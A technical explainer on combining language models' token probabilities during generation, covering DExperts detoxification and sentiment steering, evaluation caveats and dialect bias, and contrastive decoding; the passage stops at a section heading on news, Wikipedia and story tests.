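# Combining language models during generation by assigning them roles: DExperts, contrastive decoding and proxy tuning

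## How the outputs of several language models can be combined at each step

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every piece that could come next, and a simple procedure then picks one. Since these probabilities are a list of numbers, anyone who runs several models on the same text can combine the lists arithmetically before the procedure picks a piece. This can produce text that none of the models would have been likely to write alone.

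The best-known methods of this kind give each model a role. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) steered a model away from toxic text using two others, one trained on toxic comments and one on harmless comments. Contrastive decoding subtracts a small model's scores from a large model's. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) presented proxy tuning, which carries the effects of a small model's extra training over to a large model. In all three methods, a person decides beforehand which models to steer toward and which to steer away from. Other methods treat the models alike and keep only what enough of them support.

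### From scores to text

Language models generate text in tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens of thousands or more. A companion program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. The position of the cuts is partly an accident of how the vocabulary was built, and the model learns to predict only text cut in that way. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OLMo2-1B, a small open model. After the text "Hello wor", the model assigns the token "ld" a probability of about 0.0005, because its tokenizer turns " world" into a single token and the word was never split there in the training text.

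For every token in the vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. With z(v) for the logit of token v and p(v) for its probability,

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)), where the sum runs over every token w.

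These probabilities make up the next-token distribution. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the distribution, because the constant cancels in the division, so only the differences between logits matter. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose logit is 5 higher is about 148 times as probable. Each logit equals the logarithm of its token's probability plus a constant that is the same for every token.

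After the models' outputs are combined, a decoding method still has to choose each token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one. It is simple and common, but Wang, Xu and colleagues note in their survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) that it can miss a better continuation that begins with a less probable word. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable one, but very probable text is often bad. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns, and beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Sampling, which draws each token at random according to the probabilities, produced gibberish.

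Holtzman and colleagues traced the gibberish to the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together hold too much probability. If the tail holds 2% of the probability at each step, a passage of 100 tokens has only about a 13% chance of avoiding it. Lowering the temperature helps a little. The model's logits are divided by the temperature, so a value below 1 widens the gaps between them and favours the most probable tokens. Truncation goes further by deleting the improbable tokens and rescaling the rest. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, top-p (or nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced) keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, and min-p keeps every token that has at least a set fraction of the most probable token's probability.

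How much truncation helps depends on the model. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open models on school mathematics and on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Most default temperatures lie between 0.6 and 1.0, and at 0.7 and 1.0 truncation did not improve the models that stay accurate as temperature rises. The other six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro between 0.7 and 1.3, mostly because they ran on to the length limit or never stated an answer. At 1.3, truncation recovered most of that loss.

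### Untuned and fine-tuned models

The models in a combination are often one model at two stages of training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces an untuned model, which continues whatever text it receives. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Liu and colleagues used the Llama 2 family in their proxy-tuning experiments. It comes in an untuned version and a chat version, which Meta trained further on instructions with good answers and then on people's judgements of answers.

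Fine-tuning can change a next-token distribution drastically, even where no answer is better than another. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random whole number from 1 to 30 and computed the probability of each reply directly instead of counting samples. The untuned version of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, spread its probability fairly evenly, and moving 13.5% of it would have made the distribution uniform. The tuned version put a probability of 1.000 on 17 when Ansari began its reply with "Answer: ". Tuning made the distribution less even in all 15 pairs of models that gave usable answers. Comparing the tuned and untuned distributions therefore shows, token by token, what fine-tuning changed, and several of the methods below use this comparison.

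### Why adding logits multiplies probabilities

Take two models, A and B, with the same vocabulary, and add their logits token by token. Each logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant. The sum of two logarithms is the logarithm of a product, and softmax discards the constants. The combined distribution is therefore proportional to A's probabilities times B's. Subtracting B's logits divides by B's probabilities, and multiplying B's logits by a number w beforehand raises B's probabilities to the power w:

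softmax(logits of A + w × logits of B) ∝ A(v) × B(v)^w

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; softmax does the rescaling.

A product of experts is a distribution built by multiplying other distributions together and rescaling the result. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, contrasts it with a mixture, which averages the distributions. Sampling from a mixture is equivalent to picking one model at random and sampling from it, while sampling from a product is equivalent to sampling from every model independently and repeating until all the samples match. A near-zero probability from one model is enough to make a candidate very unlikely under a product, whereas an average of two models keeps half the probability the other model assigned. A product can therefore be much sharper than any of the distributions in it. In Hinton's language example, one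 expert ensures that the tenses agree and another ensures that the verb agrees with its subject. Each expert covers only a narrow constraint, but only sentences that satisfy both keep a high probability.

*Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) describes averaging probabilities as the conventional way to pool language models. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) argues against averaging because the chosen token may be very improbable under some of the models, which then have to continue from text unlike anything they would have produced. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the average, the product and the minimum into one mathematical family and compares its members on several writing and reasoning tasks. The product and methods closely related to it consistently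 did better than averaging.

### The general form, and what the weights encode

Nothing restricts the arithmetic to two models or to positive powers. In general the program computes

combined logits = z₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

where z₀ stands for the logits of the base model, the one to be modified, and the other terms are further models' logits, each with its own weight. The sign and size of a weight are the whole of a model's role. A positive weight makes the model an expert, whose preferences the combination follows. A negative weight makes it an anti-expert, and the combination moves away from its preferences. The size of the weight sets how far.

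DExperts uses one of each, with weights α and −α, so the combined logits are z₀ + α(z⁺ − z⁻). The difference in brackets is the logit offset, and α is the steering strength. In probabilities the same formula reads

base(v) × (expert(v) / anti-expert(v))^α, rescaled to sum to one.

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, use this form to make a large model behave as if it lacked knowledge of later events. One small model is trained on what the large model should forget and another on what it should retain. Where the two small models give a token similar probabilities, their ratio is close to 1 and the large model's probability barely changes. Because the small models' logits enter with opposite signs, the offset would vanish if all three models were identical, leaving the base distribution unchanged. Simply adding the logits of two identical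 models would instead double every gap between logits, which is the same as halving the temperature.

*Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) also gives a more principled reason for using a weighted sum. It looks for the distribution that minimises a weighted total of its Kullback–Leibler divergences from several models, where the divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Under mild conditions, that distribution is the softmax of the weighted sum of the models' log-probabilities, with the weights scaled to add up to one. A positive weight penalises distance from a model and a negative weight rewards it. One model under two different prompts can serve as two models. In one demonstration, the log-probabilities of Llama-2-Chat-13B under an instruction to be formal were doubled, and those of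 the same model without the instruction were subtracted. Asked about pandas, the combination gave a more formal answer than the instruction alone had produced, and included the animal's Latin name.

The weights can also change during generation. *DLLG* (2026) describes a small trained network that sets new weights at every token. In the role-based methods, by contrast, someone decides which model is the expert and which is the anti-expert before generation starts.

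### An example with three tokens

Suppose a model is completing "The meal was" and only three tokens are possible. The expert was trained on positive reviews and the anti-expert on negative ones. The numbers are invented, and the steering strength is 1.

| | awful | good | fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Expert | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Anti-expert | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
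| Expert ÷ anti-expert | 0.33 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| Base × that ratio | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

The combined probability of "good" is 0.62, higher than under any of the three models alone, so greedy decoding picks it instead of the base model's choice, "awful". Averaging the base model with the expert would have a much milder effect, giving (0.35, 0.40, 0.25). A steering strength of 0.5 gives about (0.29, 0.47, 0.24), and a strength of 2 gives (0.02, 0.79, 0.19). Swapping the expert and the anti-expert while keeping the strength at 1 gives about (0.86, 0.07, 0.08).

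Division, unlike multiplication, can give a high score to a token that every model rates as improbable. Suppose a fourth token, a stray fragment, has a probability of 0.0001 under the base model, 0.001 under the expert and 0.0000001 under the anti-expert. The ratio of expert to anti-expert is 10,000, and multiplying it by the base model's probability gives 1, which is higher than the 0.75 for "good". Tokens in the tail of the distribution, where the estimates are least reliable, can therefore dominate the result. DExperts guards against this by truncating the base model's distribution first and adding the offset only to the tokens that remain.

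Combining models token by token differs from combining their probabilities for whole sentences. In a toy experiment, Chan and colleagues ran GPT-2 on two openings, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and generated completions by multiplying the next-token probabilities. They scored 200 of these completions both token by token and by multiplying the probabilities of each finished completion. The whole-sentence scores correlated at 0.958 with GPT-2's own probabilities after "My favorite physicist and author is", while the token-by-token scores correlated at 0.090, which is indistinguishable from zero. Token-by-token scoring rated "a great guy" too high and "Carl Sagan" too low, because "a" is a likely first word after either opening. Exact whole-sentence combination is generally infeasible because there are endlessly many possible sentences, so most methods combine models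 token by token.

### What the methods need

This arithmetic requires the base model's token probabilities, but the user does not need to train the model or have access to its parameters, the learned numbers usually called weights. Log-probabilities work as well as logits because they differ only by a constant that softmax removes.

Open models give users the log-probabilities of every token, but commercial services often return only a few or none. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many providers, and found that 164 of the 710 that responded (23%) returned log-probabilities, and only for the top 5 to 20 tokens. Access is also shrinking. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), OpenAI cut the number of tokens from 20 in GPT-4o to 5 in GPT-5.2, Google withdrew the feature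 starting with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered it for Claude. A partial list still allows some steering, but the user can only reorder the tokens on it.

The models must also share a vocabulary, or the program has no matching entries to add. Hayase and colleagues avoided this requirement by converting each model's predictions from tokens to single bytes, the units in which computers store text, because bytes are the same for every model. They averaged three small models from different developers, and the combination beat the best single member on five of seven tests, though two of those leads were under one percentage point. The method is slower because it generates text one byte at a time.

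Every model has to run once for each token, on the same text so far, including the token just chosen. Merchant and Levy estimate that a base model of N parameters with two helpers of n parameters each needs 2(N + 2n) arithmetic operations per token, against 2N for the base model alone. In their finance experiments, where the base model has 27 billion parameters and each helper has 4 billion, that is about 30% more. Three models of equal size would need three times the computation of one, although Dekoninck and colleagues cut the number of model calls by up to 67% by letting the models that need less computation propose several tokens and checking them in a batch with the models that need more.

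The combination can be computed just as easily when the models have the wrong roles, as the swapped example shows. The important questions about each method are therefore who assigns the roles, what knowledge they base this on, and what the combination achieves.

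## DExperts: steering with a model of wanted text and a model of unwanted text

For DExperts, Liu and colleagues took a large collection of online comments that annotators had labelled as toxic or non-toxic, and trained the anti-expert on the toxic comments and the expert on the non-toxic ones. They wanted to stop GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages, from continuing harmless openings with insults, threats or slurs.

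A word can lead a text toward harmful content without being offensive itself. Liu and colleagues give the example "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", where "her" leads toward violence while "his" might be followed by "coat". A list of banned words would miss this difference. A model trained on toxic comments, however, gives "her" a higher probability than "his", and DExperts uses that difference to penalize "her".

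### Training the pair and choosing a token

The comments came from a public competition set up by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that built tools for moderating online discussion. Liu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators marked it toxic, and as non-toxic only if none did. This left about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 774 million parameters, on each set. The smallest anti-expert took 18 minutes to train on one graphics processor, and the smallest expert took 2 hours 45 minutes. The base model was always GPT-2 Large, the 774-million-parameter version, which needed no retraining.

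To generate each token, the program does the following:

1. It runs the base model, the expert and the anti-expert on the prompt and everything generated so far.
2. It truncates the base model's distribution with top-p at 0.9, setting the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity.
3. It subtracts the anti-expert's logits from the expert's, multiplies the difference by the steering strength α, and adds the result to the base model's remaining logits.
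4. It applies softmax and draws a token at random from the result, with no further truncation.

The result is the usual DExperts formula with the truncated base logits, z′, in place of the full ones:

softmax(z′ + α(z⁺ − z⁻)).

A surviving token's probability is proportional to base(v) × (expert(v) / anti-expert(v))^α, and every other token gets zero.

Truncating first keeps stray low-probability tokens out of the text, but it also limits the program to continuations that the base model already gives high probability. If all of them are unpleasant, the program can at best pick the least unpleasant one.

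### Why the expert has to learn from comments too

It would be natural to think of the expert as a model of good text, but it is mostly there to make the subtraction clean. A model trained on toxic comments differs from GPT-2 in two ways. It favours toxic words, and it also favours whatever is typical of comment sections, such as short opinions and replies to strangers. If these two effects simply added up in the logits, the models would look like this:

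anti-expert = base + comment style + toxicity

expert = base + comment style

expert − anti-expert = −toxicity

Real models don't behave exactly like this idealised version, but it shows why both sets of training text should come from the same place. Both models learn the comment style, so it cancels out. Liu and colleagues explain the "non-toxic" expert in the same way, as a model of the same domain that provides a more effective contrast. They don't claim it is free of social bias, because they consider such a model impossible to obtain.

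They also tried the method without a trained expert. In this variant the base model takes the expert's place, so z⁺ = z and the formula becomes

softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻).

With α at 2, this cubes the base model's probabilities and divides them by the square of the anti-expert's. It needs no examples of harmless text, which helps when someone has collected only the text they want to avoid. But the comment style no longer cancels, so the combination moves away from comments in general as well as from toxic ones. In their survey, Wang and colleagues give a general formula for contrastive decoding that has this two-model form. They list DExperts under it, although the full method keeps the base model and the expert separate.

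### The detoxification experiment

Liu and colleagues took 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages. For each prompt, they generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, with α set to 2. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, a free Jigsaw service that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1, and counted scores of 0.5 or higher as toxic. Their main measure, the toxicity probability, is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is how improbable the text is under a larger model, here GPT-2 XL. Lower perplexity means the text is more fluent by that model's standard.

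The DExperts paper compares its method with three existing ones. The simplest, further pretraining, continued GPT-2's training on the 2% of web documents with the lowest Perspective toxicity scores.

PPLM, short for plug and play language models, changes a model's internal activations during generation without changing its parameters. A small classifier predicts toxicity from those activations. At each token, PPLM calculates which change to the activations would lower the predicted toxicity and makes a small change in that direction. It repeats this several times (ten in this experiment) before computing the next-token distribution.

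GeDi, short for generative discriminators, is closer to DExperts. It uses a second language model trained to write either toxic or non-toxic text depending on a label. GeDi compares how probable each candidate token is under the two labels and uses Bayes' rule to convert the comparison into a probability that the text is non-toxic. It then raises that probability to a chosen power and multiplies the base model's probability for the token by the result. DExperts skips the conversion and uses the ratio of its two models' probabilities directly.

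| | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unmodified | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.094 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts only) | 0.518 | 32.58 | 25.39 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.464 | 40.61 | – |
| Further pretraining | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.094 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.276 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.248 |
| DExperts, small pair | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.186 |
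| DExperts, medium pair | 0.125 | 32.51 | 0.240 |
| DExperts, large pair | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.334 |

DExperts had by far the lowest toxicity, and with the medium or large pair its text was almost as fluent as the further-pretrained model's. The small pair reduced toxicity just as much, but its text was less fluent than that of the larger pairs.

The most informative row is the non-toxic expert alone, which barely reduced toxicity. Adding its difference from the anti-expert to GPT-2 cut the toxicity probability by about three quarters, so the improvement came almost entirely from the contrast between the two models. The anti-expert-only variant fits this explanation. It removed a good deal of toxicity, but its perplexity was far higher, and the ratio of distinct three-word sequences to text length fell from 0.85 to 0.73.

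A toxicity probability of 0.520 means that GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 for 52% of prompts. If every continuation carried the same risk, about 3% of single continuations would be toxic at 0.520 and about 0.5% at 0.128. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) measured single continuations directly in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* and found that 4.2% of those from GPT-2 Small were toxic.

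Two of the comparisons deserve some suspicion. PPLM did almost nothing here, but *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an earlier result in which PPLM lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.48 to 0.17. Because PPLM is so slow, Liu and colleagues chose its settings using only twenty prompts, and better settings might have narrowed the gap. For GeDi, they used the toxicity model its developers released, so the table does not separate the effect of the formula from that of the training. For the sentiment experiments described below, they did retrain GeDi's guiding model on the same reviews as their own experts, and it performed slightly worse than the released version.

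DExperts took 2 to 3.6 times as long as GPT-2 alone, depending on the size of the pair, while PPLM took about 270 times as long. Surana and colleagues reported a tenfold slowdown, from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds, with three models of equal size. That setup should need about three times the computation, so much of the slowdown probably came from the implementation.

### People's ratings, GPT-3 and a small training set

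As well as using the classifier, Liu and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare 960 pairs of continuations, with three people rating each pair. Each pair contained one continuation from DExperts and one from another method or unmodified GPT-2. In every comparison, the raters judged DExperts less toxic more often than they judged it more toxic. Against GPT-2 the margin was 10%, and they rated the two equally fluent. The margin is small compared with the fall from 0.520 to 0.128 because most single continuations from GPT-2 are harmless, which left many pairs with no difference in toxicity to judge.

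The researchers next tested DExperts on GPT-3 Ada, a small member of OpenAI's GPT-3 family that they could reach only through a commercial service. The service returned log-probabilities for only the 100 most probable tokens, which suited DExperts because it discards improbable tokens anyway. The researchers used the large GPT-2 expert and anti-expert to adjust those 100 values, then sampled from them, and the toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111. The expert and anti-expert therefore don't have to be versions of the base model, provided the vocabularies match. The same experiment would be harder now because commercial services return fewer log-probabilities.

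A small amount of training text produced much of the effect. Liu and colleagues trained each model in a pair on 40,960 tokens, about 650 comments, which took around three minutes. On 1,000 prompts, this lowered the average score of the worst continuation to about GeDi's level, and larger training sets lowered it further. This is one of the paper's more useful results because someone with a different idea of harmful language could plausibly collect 650 examples of it.

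### Sentiment

The second application was to make text more positive or negative. Liu and colleagues trained one model on about 5,000 positive film reviews and another on about 4,700 negative ones. Setting α to 3.2 steered the output toward positive text, and setting it to −3.2 swapped the two models' roles, which steered the output toward negative text.

The experiments used neutral, negative and positive prompts. After neutral prompts, GPT-2 wrote positive continuations half the time. DExperts raised this to 94% with its large expert and anti-expert, compared with 86% for GeDi, and lowered it to 4% when steering toward negative text. Prompts that had led only to negative continuations were harder to steer, with DExperts making 36% of continuations positive and GeDi 27%. Steering positive prompts toward negative continuations was easier. The positive share fell from 99% to 36%, and raters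 preferred DExperts to most of the other methods in 62% to 78% of comparisons.

The positive expert alone turned 44% of the negative prompts positive, more than DExperts did. But because it was trained on reviews, it tended to steer everything toward films, as the domain argument predicts, and its perplexity was 64, compared with 46 for DExperts. The anti-expert-only variant turned only 4% of these prompts positive. Much text is neither positive nor negative, so steering away from negative text doesn't necessarily produce positive text.

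The classifier that scored sentiment was trained on the same collection of film reviews as the expert and anti-expert. This could have biased the scores towards DExperts, although the human ratings also favoured it.

In an experiment presented only as a proof of concept, Liu and colleagues replaced the base model with BART, a model that can rewrite a sentence. The system rewrote a complaint about a restaurant with great food and rude workers as "A very nice restaurant", which improved the tone but removed the complaint.

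### What the toxicity scores measured

The main toxicity scores depend on Perspective API, which changed without notice. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of prompts rated toxic had fallen from about 22,000 to about 12,000, although the text was the same. They also rescored the published continuations of several detoxification methods, including DExperts. Further pretraining now looked less toxic relative to the other methods, while DExperts kept its relative position. The ranking in the 2021 table is therefore more trustworthy than the scores, which are not comparable with those from another year.

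Nobody will be able to repeat such a check after December 31, 2026, the service's last day according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service and published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so that researchers can still examine how it behaved.

Hartmann and colleagues also worry about circularity. Researchers used Perspective to label data, filter training text and then grade the resulting models, so a model could score well by repeating Perspective's mistakes. In the DExperts experiment, this concern applies most directly to further pretraining, because Perspective selected the training documents. It applies less to DExperts, because people labelled the comments it was trained on. But Jigsaw supplied both those comments and Perspective, so training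 on the comments gives DExperts some advantage when Perspective grades it.

Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, tested how reliable the toxicity scores were after detoxification. They filtered the training data of a model with 1.4 billion parameters, filtered its output, and steered it with PPLM, using these methods alone and together. Human raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity on average, so the scores at least partly reflected real toxicity. But most continuations that still scored above 0.75 after strong detoxification were false alarms. With the most heavily filtered training data, 30% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Once a method has removed most of the plainly toxic text, a further fall in the score may only mean that the model mentions gay people less often.

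### Harm to minority dialects

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) examined how detoxification affected harmless text by and about minorities. They applied further pretraining, PPLM, GeDi and output filtering to GPT-2 Medium, and measured the perplexity of non-toxic tweets under the modified models. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in what they call White-Aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Without GeDi, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English, and with GeDi at its strongest setting it was almost 400 times as high. Crowd workers also found that the detoxified models wrote worse continuations of African-American English and were especially likely to change the subject.

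Xu and colleagues trace the damage to the labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments mention minorities because they attack them. A model trained on such labels learns to treat the dialect and mentions of minorities as signs of toxicity in themselves.

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Welbl and colleagues tested DExperts, but it is likely to have the same fault, because its training comments came from the same Jigsaw competition that Xu and colleagues used. The non-toxic expert does not correct the labelling bias, because it cancels only what the two sets of comments have in common, and the bias is part of the difference between them. If identity words are more frequent in the comments marked toxic, the anti-expert gives them more probability than the expert does, and the offset lowers their probability in the output.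 Of the methods that Xu and colleagues tested, GeDi is the most similar to DExperts, since it also steers with a language model trained on labelled comments, and it had the worst results.

Liu and colleagues knew about the problem; Maarten Sap is an author of both papers. In their ethics discussion, they warned that toxicity classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minorities or is written by members of racial minorities, and that detoxification could therefore harm the people it should protect. They gave this as their reason for adding human ratings. The ratings help show whether the output is less toxic, but the raters judged continuations of ordinary web prompts, so the ratings could not show whether the method had become worse at continuing a minority dialect. Liu and colleagues hoped that later systems would adapt to different users, for instance by handling reclaimed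 slurs appropriately. They also acknowledged that anyone could use such a method to produce hateful text, which in DExperts only requires changing a sign.

### DExperts as a baseline in 2026

The 2021 results are for untuned models that are now far out of date, and recent detoxification research does not always compare against DExperts. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) compares its method with two newer ones that edit a model's internals. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) uses six baselines, including one that works during decoding, but not DExperts.

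Surana and colleagues repeated the original experiment on a smaller scale, with the released expert and anti-expert, GPT-2 Small as the base model and α at 1.5. None of the continuations of their RealToxicityPrompts sample reached the toxicity threshold. With prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that express prejudice without slurs, 98.5% of the continuations stayed below it. Surana and colleagues interpret the drop from 100% as a weakness against implicit hate speech. That may be right, but they also let the ToxiGen continuations run to 30 tokens instead of 20, which could explain some of the drop. The grader was again Perspective, which Hartmann and colleagues describe as systematically missing implicit hate, so the true failure rate could easily be higher than 1.5%.

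DExperts did much worse on a harder test. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) ran GPT-2 Large on 1,199 prompts labelled challenging in RealToxicityPrompts, with three continuations each at a temperature of 0.1. DExperts lowered the share of prompts with a toxic continuation only from 0.639 to 0.562. GeDi reached 0.250, and RAD, which reweights tokens using a separately trained reward model, reached 0.046 at its strongest setting. Their own method reached 0.003, but it used the grader during generation, adjusting the prompt's internal representation until Perspective's score was low enough. They rescored every method, so changes in Perspective over time cannot explain why GeDi now beat DExperts.

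DExperts evidently altered the text very little, since perplexity was 4.18 with it and 4.13 for GPT-2 alone, while GeDi raised it to 7.46. One possible reason is that after a provocative prompt, most of the tokens left after truncation lead to toxic text, but Saglam and Kalogerias did not investigate this. They also left DExperts out of their tests on newer models because its developers had built it for GPT-2. The formula doesn't require GPT-2, but a model with a different vocabulary needs a new expert and anti-expert.

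Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran DExperts on other models in *Detoxification for LLM*, using ToxiGen, 25 continuations per prompt and a different classifier, Detoxify. Their own method, HSPD, rewrites toxic training text and then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten text. The table gives toxicity probabilities for the kinds of prejudice that HSPD's training text covered.

| | Unmodified | DExperts | HSPD |
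|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

DExperts helped on all four models, most of all on Falcon, where it narrowly beat UniDetox, a method from 2025, but raised perplexity from 10.7 to 28.2. HSPD was far more effective on all four models, with perplexities between 18 and 25. Like DExperts, it uses an anti-expert. While one model rewrites the toxic text in the training data, a small model trained on toxic text identifies the tokens to suppress. HSPD uses the anti-expert only for this rewriting, which is done once, so the finished model runs alone.

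## Contrastive decoding: subtracting a small model from a large one

DExperts needs examples of the text to avoid. In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) used a much smaller model from the same family as the anti-expert, which they called the amateur. This requires no such examples and no extra training. For the 13-billion-parameter OPT-13B, the amateur was the 125-million-parameter version, about a hundredth of the size.

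Contrastive decoding is meant to avoid both the loops that come from searching for the most probable text and the drift that comes from sampling. Small models loop and drift more than large ones. Once a passage has begun to repeat itself, both models may give the repeated word the highest probability, but the large model often leaves more probability for other words. Dividing the large model's probabilities by the small model's therefore lowers the repeated word's score relative to those other words.

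In one of the paper's examples, the text so far has already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii. The large model gives both words a high probability, so greedy decoding repeats them, while sampling might pick a nonsensical word such as "Washington". The large model gives "1961", a correct continuation, a probability of only 0.1. Contrastive decoding still picks "1961" because the ratio of the large model's probability to the small model's is far higher for it than for the repeated words.

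Li and colleagues checked the idea by scoring three sorts of Wikipedia continuation, with these averages per token:

| | Log-probability | Large model's log-probability minus small model's |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive text | −0.79 | 0.21 |
| Human text | −3.20 | 0.62 |
| Sampled text | −2.93 | 0.59 |

Repetitive text is by far the most probable, but it ranks last when scored by the difference between the models. Human and sampled text score almost the same on this difference. A low difference is therefore a good sign of repetition, but this check gives little reason to think that a high one is a sign of good writing.

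The paper also interprets the subtraction using pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. A good speaker says things that are relevant but that the listener could not have predicted. The large model stands for a knowledgeable speaker and the small one for a less informed listener, so the subtraction favours words that are informative to the listener.

### The score and the plausibility constraint

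The ideal continuation would have the largest possible difference between its log-probabilities under the two models. Nobody can search every continuation, so the program scores one token at a time:

score(v) = log expert(v) − log amateur(v), if expert(v) ≥ 0.1 × the expert's highest probability for any token

score(v) = −∞ otherwise.

This condition is called the plausibility constraint, and its threshold is 0.1. It keeps the same tokens as min-p truncation. Beam search then builds the text from these scores, keeping five candidates at a time.

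The tokens that pass are ranked only by the ratio of the expert's probability to the amateur's. A token with an expert probability of 0.08 can beat one with 0.7 if the amateur assigns it a low enough probability. The original method is therefore more extreme than DExperts, which multiplies the ratio by the base model's probability.

Without the constraint, the score fails in two ways. The first is that it can favor a token that both models give almost no probability. In the Honolulu example, the highest-scoring token is "NetMessage", which is meaningless there. The large model gives it a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small one 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The first is about 37,500 times the second, so the difference in logarithms is about 10.6, well above the scores of "1961" and "Hawaii". The constraint removes "NetMessage" because its probability is far below a tenth of the leading token's.

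The opposite failure affects words that are easy to predict. The tokenizer splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the difference is only 0.0006, and almost any wrong ending could score higher. The constraint prevents this by ruling out every token except "orn". A token needs a probability of about 0.099 to pass, and all the other tokens together have only about 0.01.

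When Li and colleagues removed the constraint, the output became unreadable. Its perplexity rose from about 18 to about 200,000, and its MAUVE score, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely a set of machine-written texts resembles human ones, fell from 0.92 to 0.01. The damage was much smaller when they sampled from the scores instead of searching for the best total, with a MAUVE score of 0.85.

### Choosing the amateur

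A good amateur has the same faults as the large model, but more pronounced. In tests with the GPT-2 family, pairing the largest model as expert with the smallest as amateur worked best. Using the same model as both expert and amateur produced highly repetitive text, and using the larger model as the amateur produced worse text.

An amateur can also be too weak. Li and colleagues tried using as the amateur a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, and MAUVE fell to 0.73, compared with 0.91 to 0.94 in the main experiments. A trigram model makes so many mistakes of its own that subtracting its predictions does little to correct the large model's mistakes.

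The amateur model's temperature affects which tokens the subtraction penalizes. At 0.5, the setting for GPT-2, the penalty falls mainly on the tokens the amateur model gives the highest probability. A high temperature flattens the amateur's distribution, so the subtraction has little effect and the text becomes repetitive again. Values between 0.5 and 1.5 worked well.

The researchers also gave the amateur only the last token of the prompt, so that the difference between the two models' scores would favor text connected with the prompt. This seems to have made little difference to coherence. Raters found this version more coherent in 42% of comparisons and the version that gave the amateur the full prompt more coherent in 40%.

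Some tasks, such as summarization and translation, have no suitable amateur because a small model's most probable output is already decent, so moving away from it doesn't help. When Li and colleagues used a small summarization model as the amateur, the summaries scored worse on the standard measure of word overlap than those from ordinary beam search.

### Tests on news, Wikipedia and stories

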